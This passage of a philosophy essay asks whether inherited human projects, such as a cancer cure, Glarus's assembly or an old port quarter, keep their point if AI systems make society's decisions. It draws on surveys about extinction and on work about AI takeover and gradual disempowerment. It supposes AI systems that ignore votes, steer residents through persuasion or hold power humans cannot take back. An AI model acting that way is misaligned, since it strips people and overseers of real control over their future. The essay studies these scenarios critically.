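| B: humans decide and drop | No loss | No loss | No loss | Little or no loss |
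| C: AI decides and continues, humans in comfort | No loss | Partial loss | No loss if the AI systems share our values, otherwise partial loss | Little or no loss |
| D: AI decides and drops, humans in comfort | No loss | Large loss | No loss if the AI systems share our values and act on them, otherwise large loss | Little or no loss |
| E: no humans, AI continues | Large loss | Large loss | Partial loss, in projects meant to benefit people | Small loss |
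| F: no humans, nobody continues | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss | Small loss |

On the existence view, living successors are enough. This strictly leaves E and F open, so the entries for those cases are based on the assumption that the view's defenders also accept Scheffler's conjecture about the infertile world. On the custodial view, D is worse than C because people in C at least enjoy the benefits of what we began. On the independence view, the small losses fall on the few projects, such as cancer research, that need a future. Gray (2017) similarly argues in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive both the doomsday and the infertility scenarios.

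A and C differ only in who decides. In both, the same laboratories are open and the same patients recover. Anyone who thinks her work would mean less in C must therefore care about human control for its own sake, or think her project includes it.

B and D also differ only in who decides, but in both the project ends. Suppose a woman has spent her life recording and teaching a local dialect. In B, her great-grandchildren give it up because they prefer the language their friends speak. In D, AI systems stop teaching it. She might be indifferent between A and C and still mind D much more than B. Who is in charge would then matter to her only if the dialect dies, because she would want to know who let it die and why. That would be a narrower concern than the custodial view, on which it also matters who decides when the project continues.

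Comparing her reactions to C and D shows how much continuation matters to her when people have no say. We can then compare that with her reactions to A and B, where people do have a say. If she minds the end of the dialect only when AI ends it, she doesn't care about continuation as such.

The AI systems do the same work in C and E, but in E the human beings are gone. On the AI-heir view, their absence affects only projects meant to benefit people.

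Giving each case a score and subtracting one from another can misstate the value of survival or control. Hiller's *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (2023) shows why with the example of a traveller crossing a desert without water, carrying a basket of apples and oranges. Having all the fruit is worth 110 points to the traveller, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having none is worth 0, because the traveller would die. If the apples are lost first, they seem to be worth 10 points and the oranges 100. But the traveller could survive equally well on apples, so if the oranges were lost first, they would seem to be worth 10 points and the apples 100.

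Human survival and continuation by AI might be related in the same way. C, D, E and F cover every combination of the two in a world where humans don't decide. A mathematician might give C 110 points, D and E 100 each, and F nothing. She would be almost as content with either living descendants or AI systems that went on proving theorems as with both, and only losing both would be a disaster. We then couldn't tell from her horror at F which of the two matters more to her.

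### A cure for cancer and a tradition of self-government

The table describes projects in general, but the answer varies a good deal between projects. The cancer researcher's case is fairly simple. In A, people find a cure and use it. In B, they stop looking, so some of them die of cancer. They may have a good reason, such as spending the money on a disease that kills more children. The researcher might accept that reason, but nobody would have found the cure she wanted.

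In C, AI systems finish the research and her great-grandchildren recover. If her aim was that fewer people should die of cancer, C completes her project as fully as A does. She might have liked humans to carry on the work at her old bench, but that wasn't the purpose of her research.

D is a stranger case for her, because comfortable people can still die at fifty. The AI systems might close the laboratories because they considered painless deaths from cancer acceptable, or because they had found a way to prevent the disease entirely. She would have no complaint about the second reason. In E, there would be no human patients, though there might still be dogs with cancer, and in F there would be no cure either. Her project therefore loses very little of its point between A and C, but most of it between C and E.

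Self-government is different. In the Swiss canton of Glarus, citizens meet outdoors once a year and vote on laws and taxes by holding up cards. Suppose a teacher there spends thirty years explaining the assembly to teenagers and persuading them to speak at it. She hopes the people of Glarus will still govern themselves long after she is dead.

In A, they do. In B, they might vote to replace the assembly with the ballot box, as several other cantons did in the twentieth century. She would be sorry to see it go, but they would have made the kind of decision she taught them to make, and they would still govern themselves. If they voted instead to obey a dictator for ever, self-government would end too, though by their own act.

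Suppose, in C, that AI systems run the canton of Glarus and keep the assembly going out of respect for its history. The citizens still meet every spring, make speeches, hold up their cards to vote and read the minutes afterwards. The AI systems then set taxes at whatever level they think best. This is often the level the assembly voted for, because the citizens usually vote sensibly, but the vote doesn't influence the decision.

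Every institution in Glarus is still running, but nobody there governs anything. Someone else can deliver a cure, but self-government consists in people's decisions taking effect *because* they made them, so an AI system can no more do it for them than it can exercise for them. Britain offers a partial comparison. The monarch still formally assents to every Act of Parliament but no longer governs, and the last to refuse assent was Queen Anne in 1708.

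This isn't really C, because AI systems that ended self-government would not have continued the teacher's project. Her case differs from the researcher's for that reason. For her project, C becomes D even if the AI systems carefully preserve everything a visitor could see. They could avoid this by making the votes binding, but people would then be deciding again, as in A.

She might not lose everything in C, because neighbours would still meet and argue, and shy seventeen-year-olds would still learn to speak in public. If she mainly cared about that, much of her work would keep its point. In E, AI systems might even hold their own assemblies, and on the AI-heir view they could inherit the tradition if they valued it as she did. But she wanted the people of Glarus to govern themselves, so this project would already have lost most of its meaning when they lost control, though their disappearance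 would still horrify her.

Many projects fall between these two. A novelist who wants readers still has them in C. Someone who works for the flourishing of a small nation keeps what she was working for only if a nation can flourish without running its own affairs, and patriots would disagree about that.

### How people judge extinction

So far these verdicts rest on intuition, as Scheffler's do. The reactions of his lecture audiences are weak evidence, although a profile of him in The JC, a Jewish newspaper in London, suggests that he has spoken to so many audiences that he now has empirical evidence for his hunch. People who attend philosophy lectures are not a random sample, and a lecturer who explains what he expects people to feel has already influenced them.

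No published experiment seems to have tested the afterlife conjecture directly, by asking people to imagine an infertile world and say whether their work would still seem worth doing. The closest studies are about how bad extinction would be.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a question from Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. These participants then said which was greater, the difference between the first two outcomes or the difference between the last two. Those who chose the last two thought extinction was uniquely bad, far worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover.

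The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made 80% or 100% of people sterile but killed nobody. A third reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences, and a fourth described an extremely good future for any humans who survived. The reported percentages include only participants who gave the expected ranking.

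| Version of the question | British adults (1,251) | US adults (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not used |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not used |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not used |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The sterilisation version comes closest to Scheffler's infertility scenario. It compares A, a depleted version of A, and F. Even with no deaths to distract them, fewer than half the participants in either country thought extinction uniquely bad, and among the Americans the increase over the original question was not statistically significant. This doesn't fit easily with Scheffler's expectation that most of us would see the end of humanity as a special kind of catastrophe.

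It doesn't refute him, though. Sterilising 80% of humanity would be a tragedy for an enormous number of couples, so someone can consider this the greater step and still be appalled by extinction. Participants also didn't have to say whether their work would still have a point, so one could have given the majority answer and still have abandoned cancer research in an infertile world.

The version with the very good future seems more relevant to sidelining, since it promises a long future that is better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. But it doesn't mention who makes the decisions, so one participant may have pictured free citizens, as in A, and another benevolent machines, as in C. This version also adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so participants couldn't consider E, in which AI systems keep both. Schubert and colleagues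 attribute the higher percentages in this version than with the long-term reminder to the quality of the future, but the loss of all knowledge and culture may also have contributed.

The same question produced very different answers from 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% thought extinction uniquely bad in the original version and 95% in the version with the very good future. They had already thought hard about humanity's future and had presumably chosen their cause partly because they felt this way, so their answers are little evidence of what other people think.

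*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Practical Ethics blog post on the study, suggests that small changes in wording may have especially large effects on answers to questions about extinction, because the questions are hard and most people haven't considered them before. This is a good reason not to treat any of these percentages as settled public opinion.

More recent surveys found similar results. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said yes, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, said neither. The "neither" answers are compatible with the independence view, but people might also have given them because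 they were thinking of the harm humans do to other animals or had no firm opinion.

The participants' reasons are more useful here than the totals. The strongest included the loss of all human progress, a failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The pain doesn't apply to the infertility scenario. The loss of progress would distinguish E from F if participants meant the loss of knowledge, since AI systems could preserve and extend it. If they meant that humans would stop making progress, C would bring much the same loss, at least in research that AI systems directed. The survey doesn't distinguish between these two meanings.

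When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight goals for society, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This is weak evidence against Scheffler's claim that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because people may think extinction is terrible but unlikely. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, the researchers led participants to accept that a much lower probability of extinction would be enough to make preventing it society's top priority. This made no detectable difference to how participants then divided resources between extinction and other problems, which suggests that what people say about the stakes is a poor guide to what they will prioritize.

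Belief in a religious afterlife may matter too. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports research by Uri Lifshin that links belief in an immortal soul to greater acceptance of end-of-the-world scenarios. Scheffler restricts his claims mainly to people without that belief, so a sample that mixed both groups might hide the reaction he describes. But Lifshin's participants evaluated a scientific article about the end of the world, and accepting such an article is very different from finding one's work pointless, so the research bears at most on F.

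A large body of research also examines concern for later generations. Hiller reports that economists and psychologists generally find that people steeply discount benefits to future generations, though our spending habits may conceal what we value most deeply. He contrasts this with research on "generativity", a term from the psychologist Erik Erikson, who argued in 1950 that as people grow older, they often come to care more about those who will follow them, partly because they want to leave a legacy. Both kinds of research concern whether we care about later people, who exist in cases A, B, C and D. As Hiller describes them, neither examines whether it matters who makes the decisions.

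None of these studies compares A with C. An opinion poll on whether humans should keep control of AI wouldn't replace that comparison, because people may want control simply to avoid being killed. To find out whether they want it for its own sake, researchers would have to describe futures in which everyone is guaranteed safety and comfort, and vary who makes the decisions.

### An experiment on human control

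Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Participants would read a page about life two hundred years from now, in which everyone is healthy, comfortable and safe, and will remain so. Humans make all the consequential decisions in the version for case A, while in the version for case C, AI systems make them and no human can overrule or replace the systems. The rest of the page would be identical, including the passage on which projects continue. The other four cases would need their own versions, with as few changes as possible. Scheffler expects readers of his doomsday story to ask how they know about the asteroid and whether anyone else does, so the page should also explain that everyone already knows what is coming.

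Each participant would then consider the cancer researcher, the teacher in Glarus, and some work of their own that they hope will outlast them. They would say whether they saw less reason to do the work, cared less about it, or thought it less worthwhile. They should also say whether someone who lost motivation would be making a mistake, so that the results cover more than morale. Because answers about extinction are a poor guide to priorities, it would help to let participants divide a small amount of real money between a cancer charity and a group that teaches civics.

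If the reasoning about the two projects is right, the gap between A and C should be close to zero for the cure and much larger for the assembly. On the existence view, the gap should be small for both. With 250 people reading each version, about as many as in the British study, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation on any one project.

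The main danger is that participants wouldn't believe the scenario. Many would suspect that the comfort in C could not last, so their answers would reflect a fear of extinction. The researchers could ask participants how long they expected it to last and look separately at those who believed the scenario, though trusting people may differ from the rest in other ways. The direction of change could also distort the results because, as Hiller notes, people tend to favour whatever they already have. Half the participants could therefore read about a world that AI systems have run for generations, in which humans are about to take over the decisions.

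A useful addition would be a version in which a small hereditary council of humans decides everything and nobody else has a say. If participants thought the teacher's work lost as much under the council as under AI, they would be objecting to the people of Glarus having no power, regardless of who held it.

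## How much influence human successors would need

Influence comes in degrees, so an experiment that compares people who make every consequential decision with people who make none leaves out most of the futures that could happen. On the custodial view, human successors must be able to shape what they inherit, so its defenders have to say how much influence is enough. A high threshold would exclude most people who have ever lived, since ordinary people have usually had little say, while a very low one would include successors who could only submit suggestions.

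### Three ways to lose power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three things that AI systems could do to people. AI systems *dominate* people if they hold illegitimate power over them. They *incapacitate* people if they take away the capacity to build a good day-to-day life, with food, shelter and company. They *disenfranchise* humanity to the extent that humans lose influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Under this third definition, a single human dictator's influence still counts as human influence.

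A sidelined humanity has lost all its influence over civilisation but keeps most of its capacity for a good daily life. Whether the AI systems dominate humanity depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent and the coach acts for their sake, so it would be odd to say that he disempowers them. AI systems that governed well and with people's consent might resemble this coach, although players can leave the team if they change their minds, and humanity might have no similar way out.

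The custodial view is mainly about disenfranchisement, but Bales measures it across civilisation as a whole. In one of his cases, humanity keeps control of most of the Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Humanity would be largely disenfranchised, though Bales accepts that some people would not call this disempowerment. Yet the citizens of Glarus could still vote on their taxes, and medical researchers could still choose which diseases to study. Only people with projects beyond the Earth, such as settling other stars, would have much to complain about. So we need to assess influence project by project, because a people might have plenty over one and none over another.

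Bales also finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment depend on very strong assumptions about AI. Some systems would need long-term, large-scale goals, such as making as much money as possible for ever, and humans would have to be unable to correct those goals. A system that only has to advise on one share trade in the next minute has little reason to influence who governs the country. If AI systems wanted power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering, the systems would also have to be strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their work or fear their resistance, which Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. Even then, trade might serve the systems better than force. Bales doesn't claim that all these assumptions must hold, but he considers the arguments for them speculative and is sceptical about a takeover.

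Bales's doubts, however, concern AI systems that seize power. People can also hand over control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. A city council, for example, could give away its decisions one at a time without an ambitious AI system taking them. If Bales is right, it matters even more to know what people would keep under partial and voluntary arrangements.

### A plan for an old quarter

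Suppose an architect spends her career on a plan for the old quarter of a port city. She wants people to keep living in its narrow streets and the fish market to stay on the quay. A hundred years after her death, the sea floods the lower streets every winter. A wall would save all the houses but cut the market off from the harbour. Without a wall, the city would lose its lowest street and keep the market. People who know the quarter well and love it disagree about what to do.

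We can test whether they shape the quarter by imagining that they had thought about the wall and reached the opposite conclusion, while everything else, including the AI systems, stayed the same. If the quarter would then have turned out differently, and in the way they wanted, their judgement makes a difference.

In one arrangement, humans set the aims and AI carries them out. The council tells an AI system to keep the quarter inhabited, keep the market working and prevent deaths from flooding, and the system chooses the wall. Councils already give engineers instructions like these, and nobody thinks the engineers have taken over. But these aims conflict, and whoever weighs them against one another makes the decision that matters. An instruction to "make the quarter flourish" would leave almost all of that weighing to the system. The council shapes the quarter only if it ranks the aims itself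 or can correct the system's ranking when it sees the design.

Each generation must also be able to change the aims it inherits. Bales remarks in a note that if humans died out but left a plan for AI systems to carry out, humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. By that standard, the same would be true if the architect had fixed the aims for ever, even though her successors would have nothing left to decide.

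Under the next arrangement, the AI system proposes plans and the residents can veto them. They vote against the wall, and the system doesn't build it. Their judgement makes a difference, but only by blocking plans. The system also writes the next proposal, and the lower streets keep flooding until the residents accept one. If it can predict their votes, it can offer a plan they dislike only slightly less than the floods. A veto therefore gives them a good deal of say over whether the quarter changes, but much less over how. That is still worth a lot to the architect, because much of conservation is preventing things. It would be worth less to the founder of a theatre, because a veto can't get a play staged.

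A veto also doesn't protect people from persuasion. Bales notes that one way to exercise power is to influence what others want and believe. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Suppose the system that designed the wall was also the residents' only source of information about it, and could have talked them into either option. The system would then have decided the result, even though the residents cast the votes.

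People could also delegate the whole plan but keep the power to take it back. In this version, the council handed the quarter to an AI system sixty years ago, and the system has since built the wall and moved the market without asking anyone. The council can reclaim the plan by a simple majority, and the system would comply. The residents usually do less than they would with a veto, but they could do more, because they could write their own plan. If they had cared more about the market, they could have stopped the wall and had something else built. So they shape the quarter, provided they really could take the plan back.

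Consultation gives the residents less influence. The system holds hearings and reads every letter about the wall, but it then builds whatever design it rates best, and the residents can't make it follow anything they said.

At the bottom of the scale, people only watch. The system publishes its models, costs and reasons, and the residents may agree with all of it, but the same wall would stand in the same place if they had disagreed. They haven't made the decision, just as football supporters haven't picked the team when it plays exactly the line-up they wanted.

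People therefore stop shaping an outcome somewhere between delegating a decision they can take back and being consulted with no power to enforce their view. The fate of the quarter still depends on what the residents conclude if they can take the decision back, but if they are only consulted, it depends on what the AI system concludes, and their views matter only if they happen to influence it.

### Having one's reasons heeded

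People would sometimes influence the AI's decisions. A fishmonger might write that her oldest customers, who keep an eye on one another at her stall, won't walk round a planned wall at six in the morning. If the system hadn't thought of this and dropped the wall because of it, she would have shaped the quarter without having any authority. Scientists and journalists often change things in the same way.

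However, she could do this only because she had information the system lacked. A system that could run a whole city would probably have data on her customers' habits already, and would have made the same plan without her letter. The plan would still have taken account of her reasons, but she would have made no difference to it.

The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that something is important to the extent that it makes a difference to the overall value of some domain, compared with other things in it. Having a large causal effect is not enough. He imagines a device that lets us change the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies. We would be moving enormous objects, but nothing would be better or worse for it. By the same reasoning, letting the residents choose the serial numbers on the floodgates would give them little of importance.

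Kahane also thinks that something can be important without having any wider causal effect, because a part can add to the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his work after his death. If Brod had done so, Kafka would have influenced nobody, but Kahane argues that Kafka would still have been an extraordinarily important writer because of what he had written.

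If that is right, people can be very important to a place where they decide nothing. The old quarter would be a museum without its residents, so they contribute much of what makes it worth keeping. Defenders of the existence view could welcome this conclusion, but it doesn't help the custodial view, because the houses are also important to the quarter without shaping anything.

In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, Kahane comes closer to what the custodial view needs. He asks what kind of importance is worth having for one's own sake, and suggests that the difference a person makes should come from her own directed agency. He gives the example of someone with a rare genetic mutation that, once discovered, makes it possible to eradicate a serious disease. That person makes an enormous difference without setting out to do anything, though Kahane suspects that some people would still find some personal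 value in it. Residents would have this sort of influence if an AI system measured their heart rates as they walked past the market and used the readings to make its plan, because their judgement would play no part in it.

On the custodial view, then, people's own judgments must affect what happens, and it isn't enough for AI systems to heed their reasons. Each person's judgment needn't make a difference separately. Voters decide a landslide together, even though no single ballot changes the result. An architect who cared only about the houses might be content with a system that heeded everybody's reasons perfectly, but if she hoped that the quarter would go on belonging to the people who lived there, she would want them to make the final decision about the wall.

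The difference our successors make also needn't be large. In *The Ordinary Meaningful Life*, Glasgow (2022) argues that being important adds no meaning to a life. A meaningful life needs valuable projects, activities and relationships, but they don't have to be especially significant. Kahane agrees that meaning and importance don't always go together. Neither is writing about inherited projects, but it would be strange to hold our successors to a higher standard than we must meet for our own lives to be meaningful. A few thousand residents who decide whether the market stays on the quay are shaping what the architect left them, even if nobody outside the city notices.

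### A power that nobody uses

In the version with delegation, the council has never taken the plan back in sixty years, so one might doubt that its power to do so matters.

Work on domination suggests that people can have influence through a power they never use. Bales reports the view, which he traces to Philip Pettit, that one party can dominate another just by being able to control what the other does, as a master dominates a slave even if he never gives him an order. On this view, AI systems with enough power would dominate us even if they left us alone. If unused power is a concern when AI systems hold it, it should have some value when people hold it. Residents who like what the system is doing have no reason to interfere, and their decision to leave it alone is a judgement about the quarter.

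A power people don't need to use looks the same from outside as one they have lost. Hardly anyone believes, for example, that a British king could still refuse his assent to an Act of Parliament. After sixty years without using its power, the council may not know whether it still has it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. Its standard for meaningful agency is that people can use suitable institutions to shape consequential objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every component.

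By this standard, the councillors don't need to know how the floodgates work, but they do need somebody else who can operate them the day after the vote, perhaps a human crew or a rival AI system. Otherwise, taking back the plan would flood the town. They could test this by taking back something small every few years, such as a single street, and seeing what happens.

### Losing the skill to decide

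Even a council with full legal authority might no longer know how to use it. Krook (2025) describes this danger in *When Autonomy Breaks*. In his scenario, AI systems act in humanity's best interests. People hand over more and more decisions because the systems decide better, and they lose the skills they stop using. Eventually AI places humanity under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a court appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone it considers incapable of making them. People could then insist on deciding for themselves and get worse results, or let AI decide.

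The evidence Krook cites for this loss of skill is suggestive at best. Microsoft researchers surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and their effort shifted towards checking its output, fitting the output into their work and overseeing the task. These self-reports describe how people work with AI, so they don't show what the same people could do without it. Krook also cites a study of wages and employment in more than 160 countries, which linked technological change since the 1950s to a sharp fall in craft jobs in manufacturing. With those jobs gone, workers had nowhere to learn the craft.

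That second pattern seems the more serious threat to the old quarter. The councillors who handed over the plan had spent years arguing about drains and rooflines, and could have resumed the work within months. Their grandchildren have never sat through a planning meeting. People who could once take back the decisions they delegated could in this way end up only watching, without any change in the rules.

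Krook's best-known example is the singer Britney Spears, who spent thirteen years under a conservatorship that gave her father control of her money and much of her life. He infers from her case that humanity might need a long time to recover its skills. But he also notes that she went on touring the world and choreographing dances during those years. She lacked authority, whereas the residents would still have it but lack the skills. A power of attorney is a closer comparison. In England, someone who has given a relative lasting power of attorney can cancel it only while she still has the mental capacity to do so. A city's residents might likewise lose the capacity to take back control from AI without noticing.

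It matters which skills the residents have lost. They need to be able to tell whether a plan serves what they value about the quarter, and to get a different one carried out if it doesn't. They don't need to be able to design a sea wall, which most of them never could. People who live in the streets and quarrel about them get some practice at judging plans, and the workers in the Microsoft survey were still judging what the AI gave them. So a people could lose a great deal of technical skill and still shape what it inherited. But if nobody could say any more what was wrong with a plan, the vote to take it back would be about as useful as a veto held by people who believe whatever they hear.

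### Choosing an arrangement and being born into it

Handing over the plan was itself a consequential decision. If the council did so freely and for good reasons, it decided what would become of the architect's work, much as it would have by abandoning her plan. But its members also made that choice for everyone born later.

Being born into an arrangement doesn't make it illegitimate. Nobody alive today voted to ratify the US Constitution, but Americans can still amend it, though with difficulty. The same is true of delegating decisions to an AI, if people can take them back. The residents' grandchildren inherit the power to dismiss the AI planner along with the planner itself, so they are little worse off than people who inherit a town clerk. A new vote every twenty years or so would help, because keeping the planner would then be more like a decision than a failure to object.

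If the council gave up the plan for good, its choice matters much more, because the generation that made it shaped the quarter and left later generations unable to. How bad this would be for the architect's project depends partly on when it happened. Scheffler thinks it is enough for humanity to survive for a long time after we die, and the architect might feel the same about her city's control of the quarter. She could reasonably be satisfied if her successors looked after it for four hundred years and then handed it over, but hardly if they handed it over a week after she died.

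Bales makes a related distinction between judging an arrangement before it exists and judging it afterwards. He imagines a civilisation of humans and AI systems in which the systems have most of the control. If the systems had moral status and far outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have the greater say once they existed. But that wouldn't mean we should want this outcome when deciding whether to create them. A resident born into such a city might therefore have no right to demand that humans regain control of its plan, even though her great-grandparents were wrong to create the situation.

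Often, though, successors would inherit an arrangement that nobody had chosen as a whole. One council delegates drainage to AI, the next delegates traffic, and a third delegates rents, each for sensible reasons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that decisions that are reasonable one by one can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise what AI does.

### Influence that returns too late

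A loss of influence can be temporary, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain it. The paper also distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it for good. If a city's residents had forgotten how to plan it but could train planners again within thirty years, they would have little influence for now without being permanently disempowered.

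This standard is sensible for deciding whether humanity has lost its future, but it is too lenient for many individual projects, which can end while people are still recovering their influence. If the system clears the lowest street during the thirty years the city needs to train its planners, they will be too late to save it. After a gap like that, a choir could start again from its scores, and mathematicians could resume an unfinished proof from the papers. But a language may not survive if children have stopped learning it, and an ancient wood would be lost if somebody cut it down. The architect's successors would need to be able to take back control of the plan before the demolition began.

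## Whether art, games and private life would be enough

People with no say over the sea wall could still find plenty to do in the architect's old quarter. They could fall in love, play cards on the quay, sing in the choir and cook what their grandmothers cooked. Many people already live mostly for such things, and live well. But the architect also hoped that someone would carry on her plan for the quarter, and her great-grandchildren could be busy and happy without doing so.

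Most philosophers who write about a life of leisure have asked whether it would be good for the people who lived it. They usually imagine a future in which machines leave people nothing useful to do, which is slightly different from one in which AI makes the decisions. Sidelined people might still be useful, for example as nurses in a hospital whose policies AI sets, and people with no useful work might still govern themselves. The two futures would probably overlap, because systems that could make every consequential decision could also do most of the work.

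### Why people play games

Scheffler asks why people play games when nothing is at stake. He means amateurs who play for fun, at games that take no great skill. He answers that games create "self-contained bubbles of significance". A Monopoly player may care a good deal about putting a hotel on one of her squares, though she knows that it has no importance outside the game and that her efforts to buy a real house have no importance within it. He thinks it can be a relief to enter such a bubble, because doing things that really matter is difficult and often ends in failure.

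Scheffler is unsure whether people in the infertile world would go on playing games. We might expect them to, since the plastic hotel was already pointless in the relevant sense and the news that humanity was dying out would not change that. But if a game is a rest from things that matter, it may lose its appeal when little else seems to matter. Or people might cling to games because pretended importance was the only kind they could still find.

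His doubt has less force if people live comfortably while AI makes the decisions. They would still have dying parents, unreliable lovers and teenagers who won't speak to them, and an evening of Monopoly would be a rest from those troubles. Someone who now plays golf to forget the office might no longer have a job to escape, but most people have other worries.

Scheffler's account is more discouraging for anyone who hopes that games could replace public life. If nothing inside a game's bubble matters outside it, winning the game does nothing for a project begun outside it. The obvious exceptions are projects about games, such as a village chess club, whose founder would have successors for as long as people came to play.

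### Lives made up of games

Bernard Suits thought far more highly of games. In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell counts him among the founders of game studies. Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable. In it, he defines playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she agrees to use a club because otherwise there would be no golf.

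Suits then imagines machines that grant every wish. Anyone who wants a house only has to think of one. Nobody needs to do one thing to get another, so the only obstacles left are those that people set themselves. He concludes that people would have nothing to do but play games, and that this would be the ideal of human existence.

In a 2018 post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher distinguishes games by design, such as chess, from what he calls games by default. In Suits's utopia, building your own house or doing scientific research would be a game by default, because a machine could do it for you and you would be choosing the harder way. Danaher had always pictured the utopia as full of such activities, with people doing for fun much of what they now do from need.

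Suppose the cancer researcher's great-granddaughter sets up a laboratory in her garage fifty years after AI systems cured the disease. She works from the old notebooks without looking up the answer, and after twenty years she finds a compound that works. She might have had a wonderful time, and she would understand why her great-grandmother persisted, but no patient would be better off. If the original project was only to cure people, the AI systems finished it, and her work resembles a re-enactment of a famous battle. But if the project was also for people to understand the disease, she has continued that part of it.

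Suits anticipated that people might not be content with this. *Utopia is Intelligible and Game-Playing is What Makes Utopia Intelligible* (2016) discusses three visions of humanity's fate in his book: oblivion, delusion and "really magnificent games". In the second, people decide that a life of games is scarcely worth living. They convince themselves that houses are better built by hand than by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they outlaw the computers. Suits presents this as paradise lost, but their complaint is reasonable, since they wanted their efforts to make a difference to something besides the game. People sidelined by AI might feel the same, but they couldn't outlaw it, because AI would be making the decisions.

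Christopher Yorke objects that we can't understand Suits's utopia well enough to want it. Its games would have to be harmless and never dull. That excludes noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn never to lose, and Snakes and Ladders, which is all luck. Yorke thinks it even excludes chess, because people with endless time would exhaust it. Danaher replies that a game can entertain people for years before it bores them, and that they could then take up another. And if a machine solved a game in a way humans couldn't understand, people could go on playing as if nobody had solved it.

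Yorke also objects that a world without needs would be too foreign for us to imagine. Danaher answers that needs would dwindle rather than disappear, and that people are good at finding new ones. Once they had food and shelter, they might pursue social status just as urgently. This makes Suits's world harder to reach, but it is mildly reassuring, because sidelined people would still have some things to strive for besides games. They could compete to be the best-liked family in the street, for example, but that would not help with existing projects such as keeping the fish market open.

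In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that the end of work could be good because it would free people from miserable jobs and give them time for creativity and exploration. In an interview for Philosophy 24/7's *A world without work*, he says they could find meaning in games and in what he calls the Virtual World. His case is good for jobs that people hate. But someone who leaves a warehouse job can use the time to sit on the town council or campaign for a new park. If AI made the decisions, people would have the free time but couldn't use it in those ways, so the benefits of leaving work don't show that losing influence over decisions would be harmless.

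### Customs that robots can't keep for us

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two problems. In shallow redundancy, machines have taken people's jobs, and Bostrom's remedy is a culture that teaches people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature and conversation. In deep redundancy, even self-improvement is unnecessary, because tiny robots can exercise your muscles while you sleep and an AI system can write a new language into your brain.

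Bostrom gives his answer to deep redundancy in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). He starts with intense pleasure, then adds the contemplation of beauty and truth, and then what he calls artificial purpose, which people create by adopting a goal and restricting the means they may use to reach it. This is close to Suits's idea of a game, and like Suits, Bostrom uses golf as his example.

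Some people will want purposes they haven't made up themselves, and he thinks a few would remain. For example, if a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, sending a machine won't satisfy her. He admits that the bare version of this example is a bit hokey. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and finds it gimmicky.

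Traditions are a much better example. Bostrom says some traditions may need our own participation, so building robots to perform the rituals would not continue them. He also mentions honouring one's ancestors, one of the "quiet values" that he suggests we overlook now because suffering and injustice take up our attention. Astral Codex Ten points out that a robot can't fast for you on Yom Kippur, and that if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

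Bostrom offers these as purposes for people in the future, but they also matter to people now. A grandmother who teaches her family the Passover songs is passing on a tradition that no AI system, however capable, could continue in their place. Her family could still carry it on in a world run by AI.

People can be indispensable to a tradition they don't control, so her heirs would not necessarily be custodians in the full sense. If AI systems decided a church's liturgy, the church would still need its members to pray, but they could not change the prayers.

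However, many customs have nobody in charge of them. *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a much-discussed 2025 essay by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, describes an example from Val Camonica in the Italian Alps, where neighbouring villages had different words for the same chestnut porridge. The local dialects, some of which grew partly out of a single family's jokes, have a name for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. Young people are giving up these dialects. They drive to the pastures, too fast to name the places on the way, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop.

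The dialects are dying out because of the combined effect of what families speak at home, whether they walk or drive, and whom their children want to impress, not because a council decided it. Sidelined people would keep all these choices, because each mainly affects the person who makes it. AI systems could take control of a dialect's future only by interfering with how families talk at home. So people could together shape languages, recipes, lullabies and ways of mourning even if they made no consequential decisions. An AI system could remove from schools the dialect that the woman spent her life recording and teaching, but parents could still speak it to their children.

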